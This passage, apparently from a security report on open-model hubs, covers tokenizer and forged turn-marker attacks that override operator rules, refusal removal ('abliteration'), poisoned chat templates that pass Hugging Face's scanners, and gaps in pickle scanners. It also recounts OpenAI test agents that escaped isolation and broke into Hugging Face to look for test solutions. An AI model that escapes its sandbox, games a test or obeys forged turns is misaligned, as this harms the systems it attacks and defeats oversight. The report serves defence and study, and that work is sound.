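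They also trained models to respond the same way however the text is split into tokens. This made models from three families more resistant to the attack, though they lost some accuracy on benchmarks. The training had to include harmful requests, since training on harmless ones alone lowered the attack's success rate on OLMo only to 31.5%.

This attack looks for a damaging split for each request. Weakening refusals with a tampered tokenizer would be harder, because one set of rules would apply to everybody's requests. The effects of splits also vary widely. When Wolf and colleagues split single tokens at 526 places in twenty sentences, most splits barely changed how well the raw OLMo model predicted a chosen continuation, but a few changed it substantially. A crude change to the rules would probably make the model somewhat worse at everything before it removed many refusals, though nobody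 seems to have tested this.

Losing the turn markers could be worse. Jiang and colleagues found that every model they tested gave more harmful answers without them (see the previous section). A tokenizer that split the markers into ordinary tokens might have a similar effect.

### Forged turn markers

The tokenizer's files also affect whether users can forge these markers. The strings that represent them are public, so a user can type one into a message or hide one in a document that the model will read. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited 256 chat tokenizers from the most downloaded text-generation repositories on a hub. All of them could convert a typed marker to the same reserved number that the template uses, in which case the model cannot distinguish the typed marker from the template's.

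A commonly recommended setting makes the tokenizer treat markers in messages as ordinary text. With this setting on, 56.6% of the tokenizers were still vulnerable, because it covers only markers that the repository labels as special. Many repositories hadn't labelled the markers around tool calls and reasoning as special. The setting failed on 84.7% of the Qwen tokenizers but on none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI. Anyone who republishes a model can change these labels, on purpose or by mistake.

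Forged markers can override an operator's rules. Yang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to treat the user's message as data, then put an instruction in the message. The model obeyed the instruction 4.1% of the time when it was written plainly and 98.3% of the time when forged markers made it look like a separate turn. The researchers' remedy, which stops the tokenizer from converting typed text to a reserved number, cut the 98.3% rate to 50.0%.

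In one test without the rule about treating messages as data, the remedy also raised the average success rate of forged system turns, from 46.9% with ordinary tokenizers to 68.0%. All these figures measure obedience to a planted instruction, so they are weak evidence of whether a model would answer a harmful request.

### Sampling defaults

Configuration files have several functions, and one is to set how the runtime chooses each token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the runtime picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called the temperature, T, determines how strongly. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

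pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature makes the less likely choice more likely, whether that choice is to refuse or to comply. Suppose an answer can begin only with a refusal, which scores 3, or with compliance, which scores 0. The model then refuses 99.3% of the time at a temperature of 0.6, 95.3% at 1.0 and 81.8% at 2.0. If the scores are swapped, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 increases refusals from 4.7% to 18.2%.

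The default sampling settings come in a small file with the model. According to Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025), the file for Llama 3.3 70B sets the temperature to 0.6 and limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. vLLM, a widely used runtime, applies this file by default, according to its documentation. Modular's runtime uses the user's values first, then the model's file, then its built-in defaults. A user who never chooses a temperature may therefore get one chosen by whoever last edited the repository.

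Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, recorded which prompts each of seven open-weight models refused when the runtime always took the highest-scoring token, then sampled answers to the same prompts at an extreme temperature of 2.0. On average, the models still refused 91.9% of the prompts they had refused before. The lowest figure was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8 27B on a set of jailbreak prompts.

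Repeated attempts made more difference. With ten tries per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. Some of these answers were presumably harmless, since the test included harmless prompts that the models had refused unnecessarily. A temperature of 2.0 is far above the usual defaults, and runtimes need extra rules to keep text coherent at that temperature.

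At ordinary temperatures, the effect can be in either direction. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge marked each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the five verdicts were not all the same.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
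|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

At a temperature of zero, the runtime always takes the highest-scoring token. Larsen attributes the remaining variation to small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistent judging. Verdicts became less consistent as the temperature rose, but the models didn't comply more often. The rate of full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1.0, perhaps because some answers were less coherent. In a closer look at Llama, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable.

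A changed default is therefore a weak and unreliable way to remove refusals, because the user can override it and the model still refuses most of what it refused before. However, Howard and colleagues cite 2024 research in which changes to sampling settings alone substantially increased harmful answers from open-weight models, so a safety test should use the settings the model will run with. They also propose a fix in which the runtime first checks whether the model's highest-scoring answer begins as a refusal and, if so, returns that answer instead of sampling another. This preserved 98.3% of refusals at a temperature of 2.0 and added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts.

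### Configuration files that run code

A model's main configuration file can name Python files in the repository, which the loading library is supposed to run only if the user consents. Developers use this for new designs that the library doesn't support yet, so a user who wants the model may have little choice but to consent. Yang and colleagues selected the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories for their audit but had to leave out 24 whose tokenizers wouldn't load without running the repository's own code.

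The consent check has also had faults. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, says some versions of Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running models, downloaded a repository's Python file to the user's disk before asking for permission. An advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database describes a worse flaw in Diffusers, the company's library for image generators. Diffusers could run a repository's code without asking and still return a working model, giving the user no reason for suspicion.

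The fake Llama fine-tune that JFrog reported on 24 November 2026 relied on a configuration file of this kind. According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog has high confidence that the fake model was built, uploaded and tested by an agent running on GPT-5.4 from ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security. *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had described criminals' use of ARTEX two weeks before JFrog's report, based on research by the security company Check Point. The fake model has no known victim, and nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

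The configuration file pointed the loading library to code that collected passwords and keys from the computer and posted them to a Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. The same account then probed a tokenizer loader with nine malformed repositories. Five hours after the keys were published, it uploaded another fake model, which had no weights and seemed to be aimed at one particular system for serving models.

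### The July 2026 intrusion

Datasets also have configuration files, which describe how to read the data. Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets, so a malicious dataset can cause harm even if no user downloads it.

In July 2026, a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's dataset processing and ran code on one of the company's machines, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). One weakness was in a loader that ran code supplied with a dataset, and the other was in how a dataset's configuration was handled. The intruder then collected credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal systems, gaining access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face fixed both weaknesses and rebuilt the affected machines.

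The intruder was a group of AI agents. Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind them when it published its account on 16 July. OpenAI later confirmed that its own models were responsible, mainly an unreleased research model, along with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment with some safeguards turned off. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) explains that the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face because they guessed that it might host the solutions to the test.

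During the investigation, the safeguards on hosted commercial models blocked analysis of the attack logs because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

People who download models most need to know whether the agents altered any. An intruder who could write to public repositories could change the weights, tokenizers and templates of well-known developers' models, and a user who checked only the account name wouldn't notice. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and reported that its published software packages and container images (ready-made software environments) were clean. HiddenLayer, which recovered some of the agents' files, found a change to a container image but couldn't determine the purpose of the change. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face had checked this image.

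The intrusion and the ARTEX campaign show that configuration files can be used to run hostile code on real systems, but they are not evidence that anyone has used such files to weaken a model's refusals. OpenAI's agents were looking for test solutions, the ARTEX agent was looking for credentials, and the fake model had no weights, so it couldn't have answered any question. Someone who can run code on a machine that serves a model could also turn off its filters or rewrite the operator's instructions, but neither investigation reports that.

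## Models published openly with safeguards removed

Known cases of people openly removing safeguards far outnumber known cases of covert tampering. "Uncensored" is the general label for models with safeguards removed, though attackers have also used the label to lure people to malware. "Abliterated" usually means that someone edited the weights to remove refusals, and "heretic" refers to Heretic, a free tool for removing them.

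### How many there are

Stokel-Walker reports a July 2026 count of more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face tagged with one of these three words. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives an earlier, higher count of 8,608 repositories of modified language models in September 2025, from 1,303 accounts and with 43.1 million recorded downloads. Hugging Face had just over two million models at the time, so these made up about 0.4% of the total.

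The number of these models probably didn't decrease between the two counts. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and model cards for a longer list of terms, including "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", so the results must have included some models whose makers never altered the refusals. For example, "freed" matches FreedomIntelligence, a research group's account that is among the busiest in the results. A count of tags misses any model whose uploader didn't add one. Both figures count repositories, not distinct models. More than half of Sokhansanj's were packaged as GGUF, so that total includes many compressed copies of the same few originals.

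The choice of base model has shifted with the market. Llama models made up 65.7% of the repositories created before March 2025 and 45.0% of those created after, while Qwen's share rose from 16.6% to 32.1%.

The top five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads, and the top twenty received 85.8%. The largest, mradermacher, hosted 1,593 of the repositories and accounted for more than a fifth of all downloads. It mostly converts other people's models to GGUF, so the copy people use often doesn't come from the person who removed the model's refusals.

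### How one model becomes many

An account called OpenYourMind removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 12B and published the result, which had about 5,070 downloads on Hugging Face in June 2026. By then another account, DuoNeural, had converted the modified model to GGUF, and the conversion had about 5,200 downloads. The table compares this pair with two others from about the same time.

| Uncensored model | Downloads from its maker | Downloads of another account's copy |
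|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 5,070 | 5,200 (GGUF) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 50,300 (4-bit) | 1,410 (8-bit, for Apple computers) |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 2,770,000 | 1,330 (re-upload under the same name) |

The 27B copy exists for convenience, and Hugging Face lists it under a group that converts models for Apple's chips. The 35B copy seems to be a backup. It belongs to an account named Iambackup, which also hosts other uncensored models that appear to come from elsewhere. Few people download these copies while the originals are available, but the copies would remain if Hugging Face removed the originals.

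Some models have been through several of the processes described earlier. The name of one GGUF file with 656,000 downloads suggests that its maker started from Qwen3.6, trained it on outputs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, removed its refusals with Heretic and quantized it with an importance matrix. Another of Iambackup's files appears from its name to combine two 7B models, with refusals removed. Names are poor evidence, though, and Sokhansanj found that some uploaders conceal their base model. Nobody seems to have published a full trace of one uncensored model through an adapter, a merge and a quantized copy.

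The account huihui-ai, one of the busiest in Sokhansanj's data, also publishes in Ollama's model library. Its most downloaded entries there include an abliterated Dolphin 3.0, with 35,400 downloads. Dolphin is itself another developer's fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so two parties modified the model after Meta released it. The account's abliterated Gemma 4 had 26,900 downloads and came in 29 versions.

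### What they do when tested

Sokhansanj tested some of the modified models with unsafe prompts on subjects such as election disinformation, crime and harassment. These models complied with 74.1% of the prompts on average, compared with 18.8% for five models that still had their safeguards. Size made little difference, and some 14B models complied as often as 70B models.

Sokhansanj calls this a "complete safety inversion", which slightly overstates the result because the models still refused a quarter of the requests. The 74.1% also includes partial compliance, such as vague answers with no real guidance. The tests covered the largest and newest candidate from each model family, so they don't show how a typical downloaded model behaves. But these details can't explain such a wide gap.

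Compliance matters more when the model is capable. The most capable model tested in this way is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In August, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws and would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that modified copies were online within days of the release.

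Anthropic made its own modified copy of GLM-5.3 and published the results in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The copy with its refusals removed had the 100% rate, agreeing to carry out an attack in all 50 attempts. For more general requests, Vonk's summary reports that the original model refused over 90% of clearly harmful ones, while the modified copy refused between 2% and 12% and lost no accuracy on science questions.

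The other two techniques, which succeeded 64% and 92% of the time, work on GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it. Removing the model's refusals made misuse more reliable, but the refusals were not much of an obstacle before. Neither of these two techniques succeeded against Claude, and one isn't possible there because Anthropic controls what users can send to the model.

How much an attacker would gain depends on the model's skill. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to build a complete working attack from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56. On a harder set of tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Claude Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2, the previous version of GLM, scored zero.

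The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap. It put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models overall. On one test, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the leading model scored 44.4%. Vonk attributes the difference between the two assessments mainly to scoring, since CAISI gives partial credit and takes the best of three attempts. The comparison models also differed, and models released four months apart can differ greatly in capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a similar lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

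Vonk points out that Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to models whose weights it does not release, so it benefits commercially from the findings. Its phrase "without meaningful safeguards" therefore calls for some care, since Z.ai spent two weeks on safeguards. There is less reason to doubt the measurements, because CAISI also calls GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking released so far.

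GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, however, and is not typical of what people download. The most downloaded uncensored models in the listings above have 27 to 40 billion parameters, and many people can run quantized copies of them at home.

### Adapters that reproduce real people

For image generators, the main concern is that an adapter can add a real person's likeness. A general image model may draw a film star badly and can't draw a private person at all. An adapter trained on photographs of one person lets the model draw that person, and if the base model will produce sexual images, it can then produce fake ones of them. Sokhansanj, who left image models out of the count, notes that they tend to be much smaller than language models, so people more commonly modify them and run them at home.

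The sharing site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had then reuploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The figure covers models designed to recreate a real person's likeness, whether or not the uploader mentions sex.

The models were still online more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, which also found a model made for sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Hugging Face removed that model and some of the others after the two outlets' investigations. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many similar tools still available, including some aimed at senior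 American politicians. Most of the users identified the year before still had accounts, but some or all of their content was gone.

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, warns in *Hugging Face* of reports that users upload models capable of making non-consensual material to the platform, although the company says it removes models that break its rules. Hugging Face could find many of these models more easily than it could judge an uncensored chatbot, because an adapter made to depict a particular person is of little use unless its page says who that person is.

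### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy dates from April 2025. According to ConductAtlas, which archives platforms' terms, the policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can remove content or close accounts, and it reserves the right to extend moderation to new kinds of content as the technology changes. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to an outside dispute body.

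These rules are hard to apply to an uncensored model. It will write malicious code if asked, but it will also write love scenes and summarise court records of violent crimes, and its maker can truthfully deny having designed it for any of these. A separate clause, which ConductAtlas labels as applying to Australian users, requires them to take steps before uploading to minimise the risk that content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Because this clause is based on possible use rather than design, it would cover far more uncensored models.

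In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that Audnai had uploaded under a title describing it as abliterated for offensive cyber. Stokel-Walker found in November that Audnai still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. Audnai claims that the model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, which is within the range Anthropic measured for its own copy. An unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, another leading Chinese model, was also available.

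If Hugging Face removed the model because of its title, the removal changed what the uploader could advertise more than what users could get. But the title doesn't explain the removal well, because other models marketed for hacking stayed up. The maker of one GLM-5.3 derivative describes it as built for offensive cybersecurity and claims to have tested it by generating working ransomware. That description seems incompatible with the ban on content designed for unauthorised access. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

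GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code, has a more explicit rule for some kinds of abuse. In its policy on synthetic media and AI tools, GitHub commits to judging a project in context, including how its makers market it, what its documentation contains and which sites it links to. A similar rule at Hugging Face would give moderators a clear basis for removing models marketed as hacking tools, but not for removing identical models with bland descriptions.

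Hugging Face also relies on users to report problems. According to its document *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This keeps moderation visible, but someone who finds a sexual deepfake model of themselves may not want to complain in public.

Hugging Face is also changing owners. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it would acquire the company, and by 11 November Stokel-Walker was referring to the purchase as done. A much larger owner has more money for moderation and more to lose from a scandal. It is unknown whether Nvidia will change the platform's rules, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the content policy by 21 October.

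### Whether hubs should host them

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, the user is responsible for what happens next, and the refusals were a form of censorship. Many people also have ordinary reasons to want such a model, because refusals can obstruct novelists, people who study extremism and security staff who need to examine an attack.

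The best-documented example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 intrusion. Boudier (2026) concludes in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that security teams should have an open model running before they need it. Hugging Face adds a second reason, that the attack data and the stolen credentials in it never left the company's own systems. The episode is a strong argument for publishing weights, but a weaker one for publishing uncensored versions, because neither account mentions removing the model's refusals.

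Defenders of hosting also argue that anyone determined can make an uncensored model, and the low cost of doing so supports them. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to modify GLM-5.3 and estimates that an experienced team would need about $1,200. Sokhansanj cites a 2024 experiment that removed most of the safeguards from a 70B model for under $200. A Lawfare columnist concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should put more effort into securing their systems.

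Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that making the results available to everyone is a different matter. Downloading a modified model requires none of the skill or money needed to make one, so a hub extends access to people who could not or would not have made one themselves.

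How much a ready-made copy adds to the risk probably depends on the model. Someone who can pay to run GLM-5.3 can probably also pay to modify it, so a ready-made copy saves them some trouble but doesn't remove a major barrier. Ready-made copies matter more for models that run at home, whose users may have no technical skill, but those models are also less capable. The case for removal is clearest for deepfake adapters, because they need little hardware, the victim is a particular person, and few uses of a sexual deepfake model are legitimate.

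It is also uncertain how much removal would achieve. A few accounts supply most of the downloads, so Hugging Face could cut distribution sharply by acting against perhaps twenty of them. But the backup copies and the Ollama library suggest that many of the models would soon be available again, as happened with thousands of adapters that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face. Even so, fewer casual users would find a model once it lost its page and its place in search results, at least for a while.

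Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research on the refusal direction provided the basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". The evidence doesn't settle the matter, because nobody has measured what people do with these models, and download counts don't distinguish novelists from criminals. Stokel-Walker writes that the dangers aren't hypothetical, but he supports this with Anthropic's laboratory testing, which measured what GLM-5.3 can do, not what anyone has done with it.

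## How hub platforms scan uploads

Hugging Face relies largely on complaints to find content that breaks its rules, but it scans uploaded files automatically. Most of its scanners look for hostile code.

### The path of an upload

When someone uploads a pickle-format adapter with a configuration file and a model card, Cisco's antivirus engine ClamAV checks every file for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, this happens at each commit, or every time the owner saves a change. Cisco has also updated ClamAV to recognise dangerous instructions in pickle-based model files. Visitors see an "ok" or "infected" badge beside scanned files, and a warning if any file in the repository is unsafe. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

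PickleScan reads the adapter's pickle instructions without running them. It lists the functions they would call and compares them with a blocklist, as JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) explains. If it finds a match, it labels the file "dangerous", but it may label a function that isn't on the list only "suspicious".

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face also runs TruffleHog on every upload. TruffleHog searches for passwords and access keys published by mistake, so it protects the uploader more than the people who download the adapter.

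Two commercial scanners also examine the files. One of them, Protect AI's Guardian, checks pickle, Keras and other formats in public repositories for exploits. The company's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) explains that Guardian treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the code is for, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. The model's page shows the findings, and a public database has fuller reports.

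JFrog's scanner tries to determine whether the code is actually malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine types of model file that the scanner reads, including GGUF, and reports that scans run every few hours. The scanner also examines configuration files (JFrog, 2025). Hugging Face displays the scanner's verdict, which can differ from the platform's own label, so a user may see the same file marked as dangerous by one scanner and safe by another.

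The most recent addition appears to be VirusTotal (2025), a service that combines results from many antivirus engines. Since October 2025, Hugging Face has shown VirusTotal's verdict beside each file, with a link to the public report.

None of these checks seems to block a flagged file. Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file, but a malicious owner has no reason to do so. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a supposed LoRA adapter that, when loaded, collected information from the user's computer and sent it to outside servers. On 5 May 2026, Hugging Face had already marked the adapter as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. Companies can pay Protect AI, JFrog or Cisco for automatic blocking.

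Hugging Face's staff can disable a whole repository, as they did with the five malicious GGUF models, but they often depend on an outsider to report it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (May 2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release whose Python script installed password-stealing software on Windows. The repository was among the most popular on the site and had more than 200,000 recorded downloads by the time Hugging Face removed it. It isn't clear whether any scanner had flagged it.

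### Other hubs

Siddiq and colleagues compared the documented protections of five hubs and found that only Hugging Face had comprehensive automated scanning. ModelScope, a large Chinese hub, had no documented scanning. It only warns users about models that run their own code, and the warning comes after the download. OpenMMLab, a much smaller collection, has maintainers review each contribution. None of the five runs a model's custom code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can do little damage.

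The comparison doesn't include Ollama or Civitai. KIberblick found that the malicious model still in Ollama's library had the same hash as a file in Düzgün's report, so Ollama evidently wasn't checking uploads against all published malware reports in late November. Matching files against a list of known hashes is one of the simplest checks a hub can run, although changing a single byte of the file defeats it.

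A hub that doesn't scan uploads may still contain little malware. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and watched what each one did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face and none among 40,000 on ModelScope and Kaggle. At Hugging Face's rate, the other two together would have had about sixteen. Attackers and researchers testing a hub's defences probably both prefer the hub with the most users. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so many of the rest may have been tests or demonstrations.

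### What the checks cover

The table lists Hugging Face's checks for each artifact in the earlier sections. "Antivirus" means ClamAV and VirusTotal, and "none known" means that the scanners' published descriptions mention no such check.

| Artifact | Checks for hostile code | Checks for changed model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or adapters in pickle format | All the scanners except TruffleHog | None known |
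| Weights or adapters in safetensors format | Antivirus, though the format has no code to run | None known |
| Merge recipes | Antivirus | None known |
| Quantized GGUF files | Antivirus, Protect AI and JFrog | None known |
| Calibration sets and distillation data | Antivirus | None known |
| Chat templates in GGUF files | Protect AI and JFrog, for templates that run code | None known |
| Tokenizers | Antivirus | None known |
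| Configuration files | Antivirus and JFrog | None known |
| TensorFlow and ONNX models | Antivirus, Protect AI and JFrog | Protect AI, for some hidden rules in the network's structure |

The last row is a partial exception. TensorFlow and ONNX files can list the operations a network performs, and someone can add a rule there that produces a chosen output when a trigger appears. Protect AI looks for such rules, which it calls architectural backdoors. This check helps little with the language models in the earlier sections, because safetensors and GGUF files usually leave those operations to the runtime.

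None of the scanners in the table would detect a model that has lost its refusals, because they treat its weights as data. Ali and Case's system runs the model and records its requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or a network connection. It wouldn't detect the loss either, because a model makes much the same requests whether it answers a harmful question or refuses it.

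### Poisoned templates that passed every scan

Fogel and colleagues tested this gap by uploading several GGUF models with poisoned chat templates to Hugging Face. The models passed the antivirus check, the pickle check, Protect AI and JFrog. The researchers then removed the models but kept a screenshot of one, a backdoored copy of Microsoft's Phi-4, showing a completed scan and no warning. The demonstration was too small to show how often a poisoned template would get through. But the result is unsurprising, because the templates contained only ordinary text, conditions and loops, and none of the scanners was designed to evaluate the instructions a template passes to the model.

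When the researchers reported the weakness in June 2025, Hugging Face said it wasn't a vulnerability and LM Studio left the matter to users. Hugging Face took a week to reach this view and planned no immediate changes, though it would consider the issue in future versions of the site.

Hugging Face's position is defensible if "vulnerability" means a flaw that lets someone break into its servers. It is less convincing as an account of what users need, because the company already scans for pickle files that could harm users' computers but not its own. LM Studio, in its answer, asks users to review a program that many of them don't know exists.

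Hugging Face doesn't appear to have added a check for hidden instructions since then. In July 2026, its documentation listed pages on malware, pickle files, secrets, Protect AI and JFrog, but none on templates. Both commercial scanners check GGUF templates, but they look for templates that run code on the computer, not for hidden instructions. Palo Alto Networks, which now hosts Protect AI's threat database, describes a risk that arises when a runtime processes a template outside a sandbox. JFrog ties its check to the Python library flaw that developers fixed in May 2024. No hub or partner seems to have announced a check for altered tokenizer entries either.

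Fogel and colleagues propose looking for templates that combine three features: a loop over the messages, a condition that checks the user's text for a particular phrase, and a system instruction inserted when that phrase appears. Each feature has legitimate uses, but the combination should be rare, especially if the instruction contains a web address or a command to hide something. They believe such a scanner would have caught both poisoned files in their evaluation, but concede that a skilled attacker could disguise the pattern. The scanner could also miss a template that always adds the same instruction, like the one used in one of the November attacks, because such a template needs no trigger phrase.

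People outside the hubs have started building template scanners. *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026) describes one, and Düzgün published GGUF Radar, a tool that checks GGUF files and rebuilds clean copies. Scanning takes little computation. Hodgkinson needed only about the first 20 megabytes of each file and about ten seconds per repository. At that speed, one copy of the program would need about 26 days to process the 226,310 GGUF repositories that Faisal reports. After that, a hub would need to scan only new and changed files.

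### Gaps in pickle scanners

Scanners can miss even the hostile code they are designed to find. A blocklist can include only functions that someone has already recognised as dangerous, and Python and its libraries offer many others that can do the same damage. A scanner that reads a file differently from the program that loads it may also miss code that the program runs.

Researchers have repeatedly found and reported gaps in the scanners. JFrog reported three serious flaws to PickleScan's developers in June 2025, and the developers fixed all three by 2 September. ReversingLabs found malicious models on Hugging Face that PickleScan couldn't read properly. The German technology news site heise examined one of them and said that Protect AI's scanner and ClamAV also reported no problem with it.

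Ali and Case compared their system, ModelShield, which runs each model, with PickleScan and three other tools that examine files without running them. The first two columns of results come from an existing test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. The last column shows how many of the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face each tool detected.

| Tool | Malicious test models detected (of 84) | Harmless test models flagged (of 252) | Hugging Face models detected (of 41) |
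|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

PickleScan detected 94% of the malicious models in the test set but only 56% of those from Hugging Face. The test set may be easier because its attacks are older and better known. ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little, because ModelShield itself had found those 41 models. In a fairer check, the researchers ran the other four tools on 10,000 of the Hugging Face models and inspected every alarm by hand. Eight models were malicious, and ModelShield had detected five of them.

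ModelShield's 37 misses in the test set make it look weaker than it is, because 16 of those models only printed some text and others failed to run. But a system that runs each model briefly with artificial input would miss a model that does harm only on a particular input or date. Ali and Case therefore recommend combining the two approaches. Their study didn't test the commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, so it doesn't measure Hugging Face's full set of checks.

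One of the two real-world samples got past all of Hugging Face's scanners. It was labelled as a Qwen2 model, which would need about 300 megabytes, but its weights file was only 10 kilobytes. Loading it gave an outsider control of the computer. The model was online for three days and was downloaded 108 times before Ali and Case detected it.

### False alarms among three million models

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that M of a hub's N models are malicious, and that a scanner catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The proportion of its alarms that are real is

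sM / (sM + f(N − M))

Düzgün's scan found five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories. A scanner that caught all five and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would raise about 3,273 false alarms, or roughly 655 for each malicious model. All five were GGUF models, so scanning only GGUF repositories would cut the false alarms to about 226 and still catch all five. The table also applies the same rates to Ali and Case's sample from Hugging Face.

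| Models scanned | Number | Known malicious | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All model repositories | 3,273,389 | 5 | 3,273 | 0.15% |
| GGUF repositories | 226,310 | 5 | 226 | 2.2% |
| Ali and Case's sample | 105,000 | 41 | 105 | 28% |

The third row looks much better because malicious models made up a far larger share of that sample. The five malicious models in Düzgün's count all carried malicious GGUF files, whereas Ali and Case found theirs mostly in pickle and related formats and included models that may have been tests. The whole hub therefore had at least five malicious models, and if others were online, the true share of alarms that were real would be higher than 0.15%.

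In practice, scanners seem to do worse than the example assumes. Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 models and got 565 alarms in total. Of these, 557 (98.6%) were false, which is a false-alarm rate of 5.6% over the 10,000 models.

Vendors' accuracy claims are hard to judge without working out how many false alarms they imply. Fickling, Trail of Bits' scanner, allows only functions known to be safe instead of blocking dangerous ones. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* reports that Fickling caught every malicious file and correctly cleared 99% of safe ones. Wrongly flagging the other 1% would mean about 2,000 false alarms among the 200,000 or more PyTorch models that JFrog counts on Hugging Face. Trail of Bits also made the malicious files for this test itself, by inserting attacks into clean ones. In Ali and Case's test set, Fickling flagged every harmless model and caught only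 two malicious ones, apparently because it couldn't read the models' file format.

JFrog claims that more than 96% of the models Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning were harmless. JFrog was launching a rival scanner at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise this, but Ali and Case's result makes the figure believable. JFrog also claims to have found 25 malicious models that every other scanner on Hugging Face missed, according to DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face*. Neither figure measures how often JFrog's scanner flags harmless models.

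By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Its scanner, Guardian, flags any ability to run code, so the number of flagged models is better evidence of how many could run code than of how many are malicious.

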